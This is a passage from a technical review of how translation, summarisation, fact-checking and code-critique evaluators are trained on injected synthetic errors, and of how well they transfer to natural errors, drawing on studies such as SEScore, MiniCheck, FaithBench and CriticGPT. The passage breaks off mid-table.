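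People who evaluate translations by hand have long weighted errors by severity. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, describe a common formula that takes off 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. *LQM* (2026) adds a critical level, with weights of 1, 5 and 25. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which uses a prompted model, rates each error from 1 to 4 and adds up the ratings. *AskQE* (2025) classifies a translation by its worst error when it compares scores across levels of severity. If the dosage error gets the highest severity and each slip the lowest, the rules compare like this:

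| Rule | Wrong dose | Three slips | Slips needed to outweigh the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the errors | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Add ratings from 1 to 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Major 5, minor 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Minor 1, major 5, critical 25 | 25 | 3 | 26 |
| Go by the worst error | Critical | Minor | No number is enough |

All the severity rules score this case correctly, but under the rules that add up points, enough minor errors can still outweigh a serious one. In a long leaflet, 26 typing slips are quite possible. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that extracts text and tables from documents, caps the total deduction for minor errors at 15 points. Its worked example implies that it deducts about 10 points for a single wrong number, so a page with enough minor errors can still score below a page with one wrong number.

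Adding up errors also penalises length. Kocmi and colleagues point out that if a segment with two major errors appears twice in a text, the text's score falls from −10 to −20, although the translation is no worse. They asked annotators to mark errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. In one of their examples, a translation with a single mistake marked in two places scored 70, while another, whose only noted fault was an overliteral rendering of "tomb raider", scored 35. For ranking whole translation systems, the overall scores agreed better with an expert evaluation than scores calculated from the marked errors did.

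Estimators can respond to the severity of errors to some extent. *Penalizing Length* (2025) inserted errors into translations and found that major errors produced a much stronger signal than minor ones in MetricX-24, a predecessor of MetricX-25. But the differences can be small for real errors in biomedical translations. *AskQE*, which checks whether questions get the same answers from the source and the translation, gave an average score of 0.720 to translations with only minor errors and 0.688 to those with a critical error.

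### Weighting injected errors by severity

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Xu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) includes severity in the labels of injected errors. Its metric, SEScore, compares an output with a reference and does not receive the source, so it isn't a reference-free estimator. SEScore is relevant here because its training signal needs no human ratings.

The method starts with a sound sentence and damages it up to five times by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping words. Each edit builds on the previous one, and the algorithm keeps edits from overlapping. The versions therefore form a sequence, unlike the separately damaged copies in the Nanking example.

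After each edit, a model trained to recognise entailment compares the sentence before and after. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If the model gives at least a 0.9 probability of entailment in both directions, the edit is treated as preserving the meaning and subtracts 1 point. Otherwise it subtracts 5. The label is the sum of these deductions and ranges from 0 to −25. For example, a sentence with two edits that change the meaning and two that preserve it is labelled −12.

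The method would presumably deduct 5 points for the reversed dosage and 3 in total for the three slips, if the entailment model can handle the misspellings. But it measures only whether the meaning changed, not how much the change matters, so it would also deduct 5 points for giving the wrong colour for the tablet.

Xu and colleagues trained SEScore on 120,000 English and 120,000 German news sentences with injected errors and tested it on expert-rated translations from WMT. They used Kendall correlation, which here is the number of translation pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. SEScore averaged 0.195 over four test sets, which means it ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly. The best earlier metric trained without human ratings averaged 0.154, and COMET, a leading metric trained on human ratings, averaged 0.189. The researchers did use human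 ratings of translated talks to choose SEScore's settings and to decide when to stop training.

They also trained a version in which every error cost 1 point, which makes it possible to compare count with severity directly. On single sentences, counting was enough for most of the gain. The average Kendall correlation was 0.089 without injected errors, 0.171 with an error count and 0.195 with severity. For ranking whole translation systems, the Pearson correlations were much less regular:

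| Test set | No injected errors | Error count | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2020 | 0.204 | 0.549 | 0.706 |
| English–German 2021 | 0.457 | 0.608 | 0.629 |
| Chinese–English 2020 | 0.569 | −0.058 | 0.684 |
| Chinese–English 2021 | 0.364 | 0.278 | 0.501 |

In both Chinese–English tests, training on error counts gave worse results than not training on injected errors. The sharp drop in 2020 was measured on only 10 translation systems, so its exact size is unreliable, but weighting errors by severity gave the best result in all four tests.

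SEScore performed poorly on punctuation and on passages of more than 100 words. Its performance also depended on the kind of text in which the researchers had injected errors. The version trained on news had a correlation of −0.043 with human ratings of image captions. Training on 40,000 damaged captions raised the correlation to 0.781. On sentences written from structured data, the news version did almost as well as a specially trained one, with a correlation of 0.396 against 0.399. Xu and colleagues attributed this to similar text and errors in the two domains.

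### Ranking translations without references or ratings

Moosa, Zhang and Yin (2024), in *MT-Ranker*, gave up scores altogether. Their model receives a source sentence and two translations and predicts which translation is better. It needs no reference when in use and, according to Moosa and colleagues, no human annotations in training. The training has three stages:

1. The model learns to prefer a sentence that follows from the source to one that doesn't. The examples come from XNLI, a multilingual collection of sentence pairs with entailment labels.
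2. It learns to prefer a human translation to a machine translation of the same sentence.
3. It learns from pairs with automatic labels. Some contain two machine translations, and BERTScore, an older metric, decides which is better by comparing them with a reference. Others contain a reference and a damaged copy.

To damage a reference, the researchers dropped 15% of its words, replaced 15% with a language model's guesses, translated it into French and back, or combined back-translation with replacement. The label doesn't depend on how many errors this causes. It assumes only that the damaged copy is worse, which is safer than comparing counts, though a good back-translation may be no worse at all. (In FactCC, back-translations counted as correct.)

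On the WMT 2020 test set, the largest version of MT-Ranker reached an average Kendall correlation of 0.220 for translation into English, against 0.176 for the best competing reference-free estimator. For translation out of English, it reached 0.522 against 0.484. These results may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because Moosa and colleagues took training texts from the WMT datasets of 2017 to 2020, so the model may have seen the 2020 translations, though not their human ratings. On the newer expert-rated sets it led by less, scoring 0.124 against 0.120 for 2021 and 0.277 against 0.259 for 2022. A correlation of 0.277 means that MT-Ranker ordered about 64% of the pairs correctly.

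Removing any of the three stages made the model worse, and removing the last one did the most harm. Further training on human ratings improved results on every test set, so the ratings contained information that the automatic labels had missed. The phrase "without human annotations" needs a qualification, since the researchers used human judgements from earlier years to choose training settings and the final version of the model.

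MT-Ranker tended to rank a translation that left a source word untranslated above one that used a synonym of the expected word. Its Kendall correlation on this test was −0.30, which means it ranked the pairs correctly only about 35% of the time. This weakness fits the way the training pairs were made. Untranslated words make an output look more like its source, and none of the four methods of damaging a reference deliberately leaves words untranslated.

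The estimator outputs a preference between two texts, so a developer with a single translation gets no score to compare with a pass mark. The researchers could rank whole systems by averaging each system's chances of beating the others, but that average depends on which other systems are included, and adding a weak one raises it.

### Training signals since then

Preference training has since returned to models that score one text at a time. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, trained a translation metric, with and without references, on pairs of translations that people had rated. For a better translation with score r⁺ and a worse one with score r⁻, the ranking loss is:

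−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m)

Here σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and m is the difference between the two human ratings. The 2019 loss always required the better text to lead by 1 point, whereas this one requires a larger lead when people rated the better translation much higher, so it accounts for the severity of errors through the ratings. When both metrics used the same underlying language model and had references, ReMedy agreed with human raters on 55.4% of comparisons between single translations, against 54.5% for a metric trained to predict ratings directly. On comparisons between whole systems, the figures were 85.8% and 82.8%.

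The loss still depends only on a difference between scores, so the scores kept growing without limit when Tan and Monz trained their estimator. They added a penalty for scores above 3 or below −3, and afterwards rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. They chose the scale that spread the scores most evenly, which makes differences easier to see but doesn't make 0.5 or any other value the threshold for an acceptable translation.

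Work on grammar correction has developed similarly. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, trained a reference-free model on human preferences between corrected sentences. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) replaced the human preferences with synthetic ones from several LLM judges that agree on which correction is better. Each label reflects the whole sentence, but also any mistake the judges share.

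Severity-weighted error counts can also train generators. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) trains a system that shows clothes on a picture of a customer, using errors that a judge model finds, with different weights for major and minor ones. Instead of counting errors, *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) prompts a language model to damage a text to a stated level, from a harmless paraphrase to severe hallucination. It uses these levels to test metrics, not to train them.

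In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) worked on the same task as Dušek and colleagues but trained their model to label individual facts. It labels each fact in the data as correct, incorrect or omitted in the text, and any fact that appears only in the text as extra. In their example, a short biography of Marie Curie gets three facts right and one wrong, omits one and adds two. Precision is the share of facts in the text that are correct, 3 of 6. Recall is the share of facts in the data that the text states correctly, 3 of 5. A score of 1 always means that the model found no errors, and a reader can check the labels behind any score. However, every fact counts equally, so a wrong dose would lower the score no more than a wrong colour.

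The training errors are again synthetic. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues mostly made them by changing the data rather than the text, for instance by deleting a fact that the text states or swapping the subject and object of a relation. They checked 180 examples by hand and found that the intended error and its label were valid in 93.9%, while 14.4% contained other, unlabeled errors.

On new examples with the same kinds of injected errors, the best of the trained models had an average F1 of 91.7%, against 59.2% for prompted GPT-5.1. Its lowest score was 81.3%, on extra facts, which it has to find from the text because nothing in the data corresponds to them. The comparison favours the trained model because it had learned from errors made by the same procedure as those in the test, while GPT-5.1 had only a description of the labels.

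## What happens when the test errors come from real summarisation systems

Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained detectors only on injected errors, then tested them on new injected errors and on errors made by summarisation systems. Comparing the two results directly measures the transfer gap, which the dialogue-system studies did not do.

The summarisers are long out of date, but the study is worth describing in detail because it varies the injected errors, the detector and the kind of summary separately.

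### Two training sets and three detectors

Goyal and Durrett used two datasets of news articles with summaries. A system trained on XSum, which contains BBC articles, learns to restate a whole article in one sentence. Summaries in CNN/Daily Mail are several sentences long and reuse much of the article's wording.

For each collection, they made two sets of injected errors. One had about 50,000 examples made with the FactCC rules, such as swapping names and numbers. The other had 40,000 examples made from low-ranked paraphrases.

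They trained three detectors on each set, all starting from ELECTRA, a small pretrained language model with 110 million parameters:

- The **whole-summary detector** reads the article and the summary together and outputs one probability that the summary is faithful.
- The **relation detector** judges each grammatical relation between two words and flags the summary if any relation lacks support. In one of the paper's examples, the article supports the link between "seven" and "games" but not the link between "arrested" and "games", since nobody arrested the games.
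- The **weakly supervised relation detector** makes the same judgements but learns only from labels on whole summaries. Its training assumes that every relation in a sound summary has support, and that a flawed summary has at least one unsupported relation that doesn't occur in the article. If two relations are candidates and the detector gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 of being supported, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and training pushes that figure up.

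For natural errors in CNN/Daily Mail, Goyal and Durrett used 503 summaries that Kryściński and colleagues had labelled. These summaries came from ten systems. For XSum, they used 500 examples from an earlier human-labelled collection of reference summaries and summaries from four systems.

### Results on injected and natural errors

The scores are balanced accuracy in per cent, so 50 is chance.

| Training errors | Detector | CNN/Daily Mail, injected | CNN/Daily Mail, natural | XSum, injected | XSum, natural |
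|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Whole-summary | 96.4 | 72.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 |
| Rules | Relation | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| Rules | Weakly supervised | 94.8 | 75.2 | 95.3 | 53.6 |
| Paraphrases | Whole-summary | 91.2 | 64.4 | 97.9 | 54.2 |
| Paraphrases | Relation | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |
| Paraphrases | Weakly supervised | 97.8 | 71.1 | 95.9 | 51.6 |

Every detector scored above 90% on new injected errors. On natural errors, scores were 19 to 27 points lower for CNN/Daily Mail and 42 to 45 points lower for XSum. With only 500 test examples, none of those XSum scores clearly differs from chance.

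The scores on injected errors were also a poor guide to which detector to choose. Among the three trained on rule-made errors in CNN/Daily Mail, the whole-summary detector did best on injected errors and worst on natural ones. Three detectors are too few to establish a pattern, but the training curves are further evidence. During training, accuracy on injected errors rose steadily while accuracy on natural errors fluctuated, especially for detectors trained on rule-made errors. A developer who tracked only accuracy on injected errors could have unknowingly stopped training when accuracy on natural errors was low. For CNN/Daily Mail, Goyal and Durrett used human-labelled validation examples to choose which version of each detector to keep, so even the 76.7% depends partly on human labels.

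The remaining 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries made much better training data than the tens of thousands of automatic examples. The relation detector reached 78.7% on XSum's natural errors, compared with 70.9% for the weakly supervised detector and 65.6% for the whole-summary detector. Much of the gain came from the annotators' marks on the faulty words, which only the relation detector could use.

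The test data closely resembled the training data because both came from the same collection. Goyal and Durrett partly addressed this concern by leaving one summarisation system out of training at a time. Detectors trained without a system's outputs did about as well on them as detectors trained with them, with scores between 74.1% and 85.3%. But all of those systems had been trained to summarise using XSum.

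On CNN/Daily Mail, the best detector trained on the human labels scored 55.9%, compared with 76.7% for the best detector trained on rule-made errors. So labels on natural errors do not ensure transfer either. They helped only where the test systems made the same sorts of mistakes as the systems in the training data.

### How the mix of errors changes the result

Goyal and Durrett read summaries from both collections and sorted the errors. They used 100 XSum summaries by BART, then a leading summarisation model, and 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries from ten systems. In XSum, 60% of BART's errors added something that wasn't in the article. In CNN/Daily Mail, additions were rare, and most errors mixed up who did what when a system shortened or merged sentences. The rules mostly produced wrong names and numbers. (The sample is small and the sorting was partly a matter of judgement. On 50 summaries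 that both researchers read, they agreed on what counted as an error 74% of the time.)

A simple formula shows why such differences matter:

D = Σ pₖdₖ

- D is the detection rate on natural errors.
- pₖ is the share of natural errors that belong to type k.
- dₖ is the detection rate for errors of type k, with the threshold fixed.

Here is an invented example with three types of error:

| Type | Detection rate | Share of injected errors | Share of natural errors |
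|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name or number | 0.95 | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong relation between correct names | 0.55 | 15% | 40% |
| Invented detail | 0.30 | 5% | 40% |

On the injected errors, the detection rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.86. On the natural errors, it is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.53. The same detector has a lower rate here because a smaller share of the natural errors are of the type it detects well. If it also flags 10% of sound summaries in both tests, its balanced accuracy falls from about 88% to about 72%, roughly the drop seen on CNN/Daily Mail.

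The collapse on XSum needs a further explanation, because balanced accuracy would be 60% even if every natural error in the example were an invented detail. A detector scores 50% when it flags sound and flawed summaries equally often, so the XSum detectors must have missed nearly all the common errors, raised many more false alarms, or both. The labels are one likely cause. The paraphrases started from XSum's reference summaries, which Goyal and Durrett's automatic methods treated as sound, although most contain unsupported details. A detector trained on these paraphrases learns to accept invented details. False alarms, which the formula leaves out, can also rise when real sound summaries are worded more freely than the sound training examples.

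Using the same dₖ for both tests assumes that injected and natural errors of one type are equally hard to detect, which can be false. The rule-made errors about events, for example, were mostly pronoun swaps, so a high detection rate for them would have revealed little about sentences that a system had merged wrongly. A random swap can also leave an odd sentence, such as one in which a city coaches a football club, while a summariser that confuses two people tends to write a coherent sentence about the wrong one. But natural errors could also be easier to detect, since a weak system may make more obvious mistakes than the injected ones.

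The gap between the two detection rates therefore has two parts:

gap = Σ (qₖ − pₖ)dₖ + Σ pₖ(dₖ − d′ₖ)

Here qₖ is the share of type k among injected errors, and d′ₖ is the detection rate on natural errors of that type. Suppose the detector in the example catches 40% of natural relation errors instead of 55%. The detection rate on natural errors then falls further, to 0.47. The change in the mix of error types accounts for 0.33 of the gap, and the lower detection rate on relation errors accounts for 0.06. A developer can estimate the effect of the mix by sorting a modest number of natural errors by type, and can reduce it by injecting errors in the same proportions. Estimating the effect of lower detection rates requires running the detector on natural errors.

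### When theory guarantees transfer

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, study the problem for any classifier with two labels. Real examples come from a distribution P and synthetic ones from Q. They assume that the chance of an example having a given label depends only on the example, not on which distribution it came from. For an estimator, an example would be a source and its output.

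Transfer from injected errors (Q) to natural errors (P) works if Q covers P, meaning that any set of examples with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. The density ratio, which measures how much more common an example is under P than under Q, must also not be too large. In the hypothetical example, invented details are eight times as common among natural errors as among injected ones. That ratio is finite, so enough training data could make up for it. If the injection method never invented a detail, no amount of data could guarantee success on such errors.

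With n synthetic training examples, the classifier's error on real data, beyond the lowest error that any classifier could reach, is at most a constant times

(ε + rₙ)^(1/(2t))

- ε measures how far the best available model is from the true label probabilities.
- rₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- t is 1 if the density ratio has an upper limit. It is larger if only some average of the ratio's powers is finite.

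If ε is zero, halving this bound takes 16 times as much training data when t is 1 and 256 times as much when t is 2. These are upper bounds, so training may do better in practice.

Odunlami and colleagues prove that when the synthetic distribution Q doesn't cover the real distribution P, a sufficiently flexible model can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and nearly always wrong on the real examples that Q misses. This holds even with unlimited synthetic data, and even if the two distributions are very close by a common measure of distance. Nothing computed from synthetic data alone can distinguish such a model from a good one. They prove that the bad model exists, but not that ordinary training would find it.

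A guarantee is possible again if neither the model's score nor the true log-odds of the label can change quickly between nearby examples. A correct answer on a synthetic example then carries over to nearby real examples, and the additional error on real examples is at most the probability that a real example has no such synthetic neighbour. This condition suits text poorly unless the distance measure captures meaning. For example, "six weeks" and "six months" differ by one word, but one of them makes the library summary false.

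The experiments use simple geometric data and images, not text. Odunlami and colleagues took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, used a model to caption them and had four image generators recreate the scenes. They trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. Its error rate was up to 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones, so a model can in practice do well on synthetic images and fail on real ones. But when they trained 90 ordinary network designs on synthetic images alone, the designs that did better on synthetic images also tended to do better on real ones. For the best of the four generators, error on synthetic images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real ones.

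This last result is the most encouraging one for anyone who tests on synthetic data, but Odunlami and colleagues can't fully explain it. It may not carry over to errors injected into text. Their generators recreated each photograph's content from a description, whereas a rule that swaps names isn't designed to reproduce what a summariser does. The assumption about labels can also fail for estimators. In XSum's reference summaries, for example, the automatic method labels an unsupported detail as sound, while a human annotator labels it as an error.

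### MiniCheck's better results

*MiniCheck* (2024) is the best evidence that synthetic training can work on natural errors. It describes small fact-checking models that judge whether a document supports a sentence. The models are trained on examples that require combining facts from several places.

One method starts with a claim, such as "The library will close for six weeks." (The example is invented.) GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences that support it only when taken together:

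> The library closes on 3 June.

> It reopens on 15 July.

GPT-4 then writes one document that contains both pieces of information and another that leaves one out. The claim stays the same, but only the first document supports it. GPT-4 also checks that the remaining information doesn't support the fact in some other way. Another method starts with human-written documents, has GPT-4 summarise parts of them, and removes sentences from the documents one at a time.

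The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The main model also learned from 21,000 examples in ANLI, a collection in which people wrote sentence pairs designed to fool entailment models. The researchers tested it on LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten human-labelled datasets. Nobody had injected errors into these, and most of the sentences came from language models. Without adjusting the threshold to each dataset, the results were:

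| Model or training data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| ANLI examples only | 59.9% |
| ANLI and documents written for claims | 71.5% |
| ANLI and claims written for documents | 72.7% |
| ANLI and both synthetic sets (MiniCheck) | 74.7% |
| AlignScore, the best earlier specialised model | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 75.3% |

MiniCheck came within a point of GPT-4, and checking the 13,000 test examples cost $0.24 instead of $107. AlignScore had learned from 4.7 million examples. On summaries from XSum systems, MiniCheck scored 74.3%, against 59.4% without the synthetic data. (This test includes other summarisers, so the score is not directly comparable with the 51% to 54% in Goyal and Durrett's study.)

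The gain of 14.8 points overstates how much the synthetic data improved the model's ability to tell supported from unsupported claims. When the researchers used human-labelled examples to set a separate threshold for each dataset, the model trained only on ANLI rose to 69.1% and MiniCheck to 75.1%, which reduced the gain to 6 points. Most of the rest came from putting the scores on a scale where 0.5 was a sensible cut-off. Adding the 14,000 examples to AlignScore raised its result only from 70.4% to 72.7%. These are real improvements on natural errors, but a balanced accuracy of about 75% still leaves many mistakes. Results also varied by dataset, from 59.0% on answers to experts' questions to 86.2% on one of the other question-answering datasets.

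MiniCheck differs from the 2021 detectors in too many ways to credit the training errors alone. Its main model is seven times as large, and the ANLI examples are human-written. But the method of making the errors did matter. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 to inject errors into summary sentences, a model trained on the result scored below chance on examples whose claims required combining two sentences. These test examples were also synthetic, but they show that you can't judge how hard a training set is from the fact that GPT-4 wrote it.

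### Hard cases from newer models

Detectors that do well on average can still do poorly on difficult outputs. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept passages for which popular detectors often disagreed about the summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the errors. Three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0% balanced accuracy, close to chance. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo used as a judge, scored 57.7%.

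The low scores are partly a result of the selection, which used five detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. If they split three to two on a summary, two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on it can only be 40% or 60%. MiniCheck wasn't one of the five, so its scores are fairer, but it was still tested only on passages where other detectors disagreed. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of detectors and language models may not hold for ordinary summaries.

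Some of the labels are also debatable. The annotators could call an error "questionable" if readers might disagree about it, and the detector test counted those summaries as flawed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators was 0.75 when the choice was between clearly sound and clearly unacceptable summaries, and 0.58 when questionable ones formed a separate class. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

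FaithBench therefore limits what we can conclude from MiniCheck's results. A detector that matches GPT-4 on average may be of little use on the outputs where a second opinion would help most. This weakness wasn't specific to detectors trained on synthetic errors, though, since the prompted judges did hardly better.

Human-labelled examples appear to help here, as they did on XSum. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, which gives a judge model human-labelled examples in its prompt. On FaithBench, GPT-4o reached 79.5% with this method, compared with 56.3% in the original test without examples. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0%, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 60.8%. The two studies used different prompts and slightly different sets of articles, so the examples may not account for the whole improvement.

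*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a human-labelled benchmark with longer inputs, for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Leading detectors again fell well short of the best possible score, and a plain LLM judge was competitive with specialised methods. The benchmark also includes four sets of deliberately corrupted labels, and label errors made detection worse. This matters for synthetic training data, whose labels are often imperfect. When three of MiniCheck's researchers checked 80 of its training examples by hand, about four out of five of the automatic labels were right.

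### Too few natural errors to train on

Human-labelled natural errors are useful, but *MiniCheck* gives the usual reasons for not training on them: they are hard to label at scale, and most existing datasets of them are for testing only. The amount of labelling needed depends heavily on how often a system fails. XSum systems made errors so often that 2,000 labelled summaries contained plenty of them. Only 14% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries in Goyal and Durrett's comparison contained errors, so 2,000 of those would yield about 280 summaries with errors. In Lin and colleagues' sample of real peer reviews, only 20 of 1,161 were flawed, so finding 2,000 flawed reviews would mean reading about 116,000.

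The same peer reviews provide some of the best evidence in favour of training on injected errors. Lin and colleagues trained a detector only on injected errors in reviews from one conference, ICLR, and tested it on real reviews from another, NeurIPS. It caught all 20 natural errors and flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, for a balanced accuracy of 89%. The sample is small, and a detector that catches 86% of errors would still find all 20 about one time in twenty. The test also includes only errors that human readers noticed, which may be easier to detect than the ones they missed. Still, a detector whose training did not transfer to natural errors at all would have missed most of the 20.

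Companies run into the same shortage. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, studied text that language models had written for the travel company Expedia, such as summaries of customer calls and descriptions of holiday homes. Their 468 outputs from production contained too few hallucinations for a study, so they had GPT-4o create some. One edit changed a booking's price from 1,078.84 to 899.50 Canadian dollars. Another kept the price but added that this was roughly the cost of a new iPhone 14. Training a small entailment model on such edits improved its scores overall. The study is good evidence of the shortage, but the improvement is weak evidence that synthetic errors solve it, because the flawed texts in the test were also synthetic and a summariser is unlikely to make an error like the iPhone comparison.

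The shortage is a better reason to train on injected errors than to rely on them for testing. Developers may be able to collect a few hundred examples for a test even when they can't collect thousands for training, and Lin and colleagues learned something useful from only 20. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, use the term semi-natural data for a compromise between the two kinds of error. Developers let a model make its own mistakes but set up conditions in which it makes more of them, for instance by withholding a document it needs to answer a question, or by choosing user requests that are likely to cause trouble. Annotators then find more errors per hour, but the mix is still not the natural one, because it contains too many of the kinds of error that those conditions provoke.

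## Making the training errors closer to the real ones

When natural errors are too scarce to train on, developers can try to inject errors that resemble them more closely. OpenAI paid people to write subtle bugs, machine translation researchers had translation models produce the errors, and Google targeted errors that its own estimator missed. A detector from 2026 was instead trained on unaltered outputs in which other language models had marked the errors. OpenAI and Google both tested on injected and natural errors, and both found a smaller gain on the natural ones.

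### Bugs written by people

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to critique answers to programming questions. Given a question and an answer, it quotes parts of the answer and comments on what is wrong with them. It gives no score, but it needs no reference solution, and most of its training data contained injected errors. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study now matters mainly for how OpenAI made the errors and tested CriticGPT.

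Contractors from the pool that worked on ChatGPT's training data inserted the bugs. Each took a ChatGPT answer, added one or more bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. Suppose the answer charges a library fine when a book is more than 14 days late. A contractor might change the condition to "14 days or more". The program would still run and give the right result for almost every borrower.

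OpenAI wanted bugs that the current critic would miss. The contractors could run a critic on the altered code, and OpenAI told them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement is mild, since a bug that the critic catches half the time passes with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and one that it catches nine times out of ten still passes 27% of the time. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the requirement, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The contractors tested their bugs first against ChatGPT and later against an early CriticGPT, so the test changed as the critic improved.

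After inserting a bug, the contractor ranked their own description of it alongside three machine-written critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict such rankings, and CriticGPT was then trained with reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Knowing about a specific bug made critiques easier to rank, because contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall but agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned that bug. When McAleese and colleagues trained a critic only on critiques of unaltered code, it did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs, as judged by GPT-4. They suspect that the contractors' disagreements had produced a worse reward model. If so, the inserted bugs helped at least partly by making the human judgements more reliable, which they could do without closely resembling ChatGPT's own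 mistakes.

### Results on inserted and natural bugs

The natural bugs in the test came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault. They were less severe on average than the inserted bugs and easier for people to find, as expected of bugs that a rater had already caught. The detection rate on this set is therefore weak evidence of how often natural bugs that raters overlook would be detected.

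Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's in 62.8% of comparisons on natural bugs. The human reviewers had an easier task on the natural bugs, so the narrower lead doesn't by itself mean that CriticGPT did worse there.

The comparison with ChatGPT is better evidence of a transfer gap. After reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than prompted ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues estimate, by simple extrapolation, that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match it. Yet on natural bugs, this version of CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, the effect of a mismatched error mix described earlier.

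ChatGPT had also received more training, so McAleese and colleagues trained a version of it with an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's. Compared with this version, CriticGPT made fewer false claims about natural bugs and missed fewer of them. The tampered data was therefore better than ordinary chat data for training a critic, even one meant to find natural bugs.

A search step recovered much of the lost thoroughness. It generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest total score, which was the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage the critique commented on. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also included more trivial or imaginary ones. With this step, CriticGPT was more thorough than ChatGPT on both kinds of bug, and contractors preferred its critiques of natural bugs in 62.7% of comparisons. It still raised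 far more false alarms than human reviewers.

OpenAI also tried the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who read its critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers rated flawless. Some of the difference could come from the critiques' influence on the reader, but the result suggests that the training carried over to other tasks.

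A test with objective answers was less encouraging. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem and had to pick the one that passed the problem's tests. Critiques from an early model without the search step did not significantly help them.

### Checking for traces of editing

An edited program may contain signs of the edit as well as the bug, such as a comment that no longer matches the code. An estimator could learn to detect those signs, score well on injected errors and fail on natural ones. To check, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tampered from untampered code. Small classifiers struggled, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. This suggests that tampering left no obvious signs, since a small classifier should have found them.

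The success of the larger classifiers is harder to interpret because a tampered program is both edited and wrong, so a classifier could succeed by recognising either the edit or the bug. A clearer test would include programs that contractors had edited without breaking them, much as Kryściński and colleagues added noise to both sound and flawed summaries.

Another result suggests that CriticGPT didn't depend on whatever the classifiers had learned. McAleese and colleagues took the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, and critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of them.

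Neither OpenAI's classifiers nor Lin and colleagues' test with other editing models measures whether the synthetic errors are ones that systems make. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs differ considerably from ChatGPT's natural ones, and they suggest training models to insert the bugs.

### Errors from a translation model

In machine translation, a developer can easily get realistic errors by running a translation model on sentences that already have a human translation. Tuan, El-Kishky and colleagues (2021), in *Quality Estimation without Human-labeled Data*, compared this method with masking. They built two training sets from pairs of matching Wikipedia sentences in two languages. One contained a translation model's output for each source sentence. For the other, they masked, deleted and inserted words in the human translation and had a language model fill the gaps.

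They labelled both sets automatically by finding the fewest edits that would turn the flawed text into the human translation. They marked as "bad" every word that needed replacing or deleting and every gap where a word was missing. Unlike the labels that Goyal and Durrett attached to grammatical relations, these labels can record an omission. They also gave each sentence a score based on its share of edits.

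Bilingual volunteers found that the two methods produced different errors:

- **Deletions.** The translation model left out words without spoiling the sentence. Masking could turn "new york restaurants" into "new restaurants".
- **Insertions.** Most of the translation model's extra or missing words came from a change of word order, such as moving "in california". Masking added words that seemed random.
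- **Substitutions.** The translation model often chose a word with a quite different meaning. Masking tended to choose a similar one, such as "powerful tea" for "strong tea".

Tuan and colleagues describe the translation model's errors as subtle and the masking errors as catastrophic, although the reverse seems to be true of the substitutions.

They then trained the same estimator on each set and tested it on translations that people had corrected. For single words they used the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and gives no credit for labelling every word "good". For sentences they used the Pearson correlation.

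| Training data | Words, English–German | Words, English–Chinese | Sentences, English–German | Sentences, English–Chinese |
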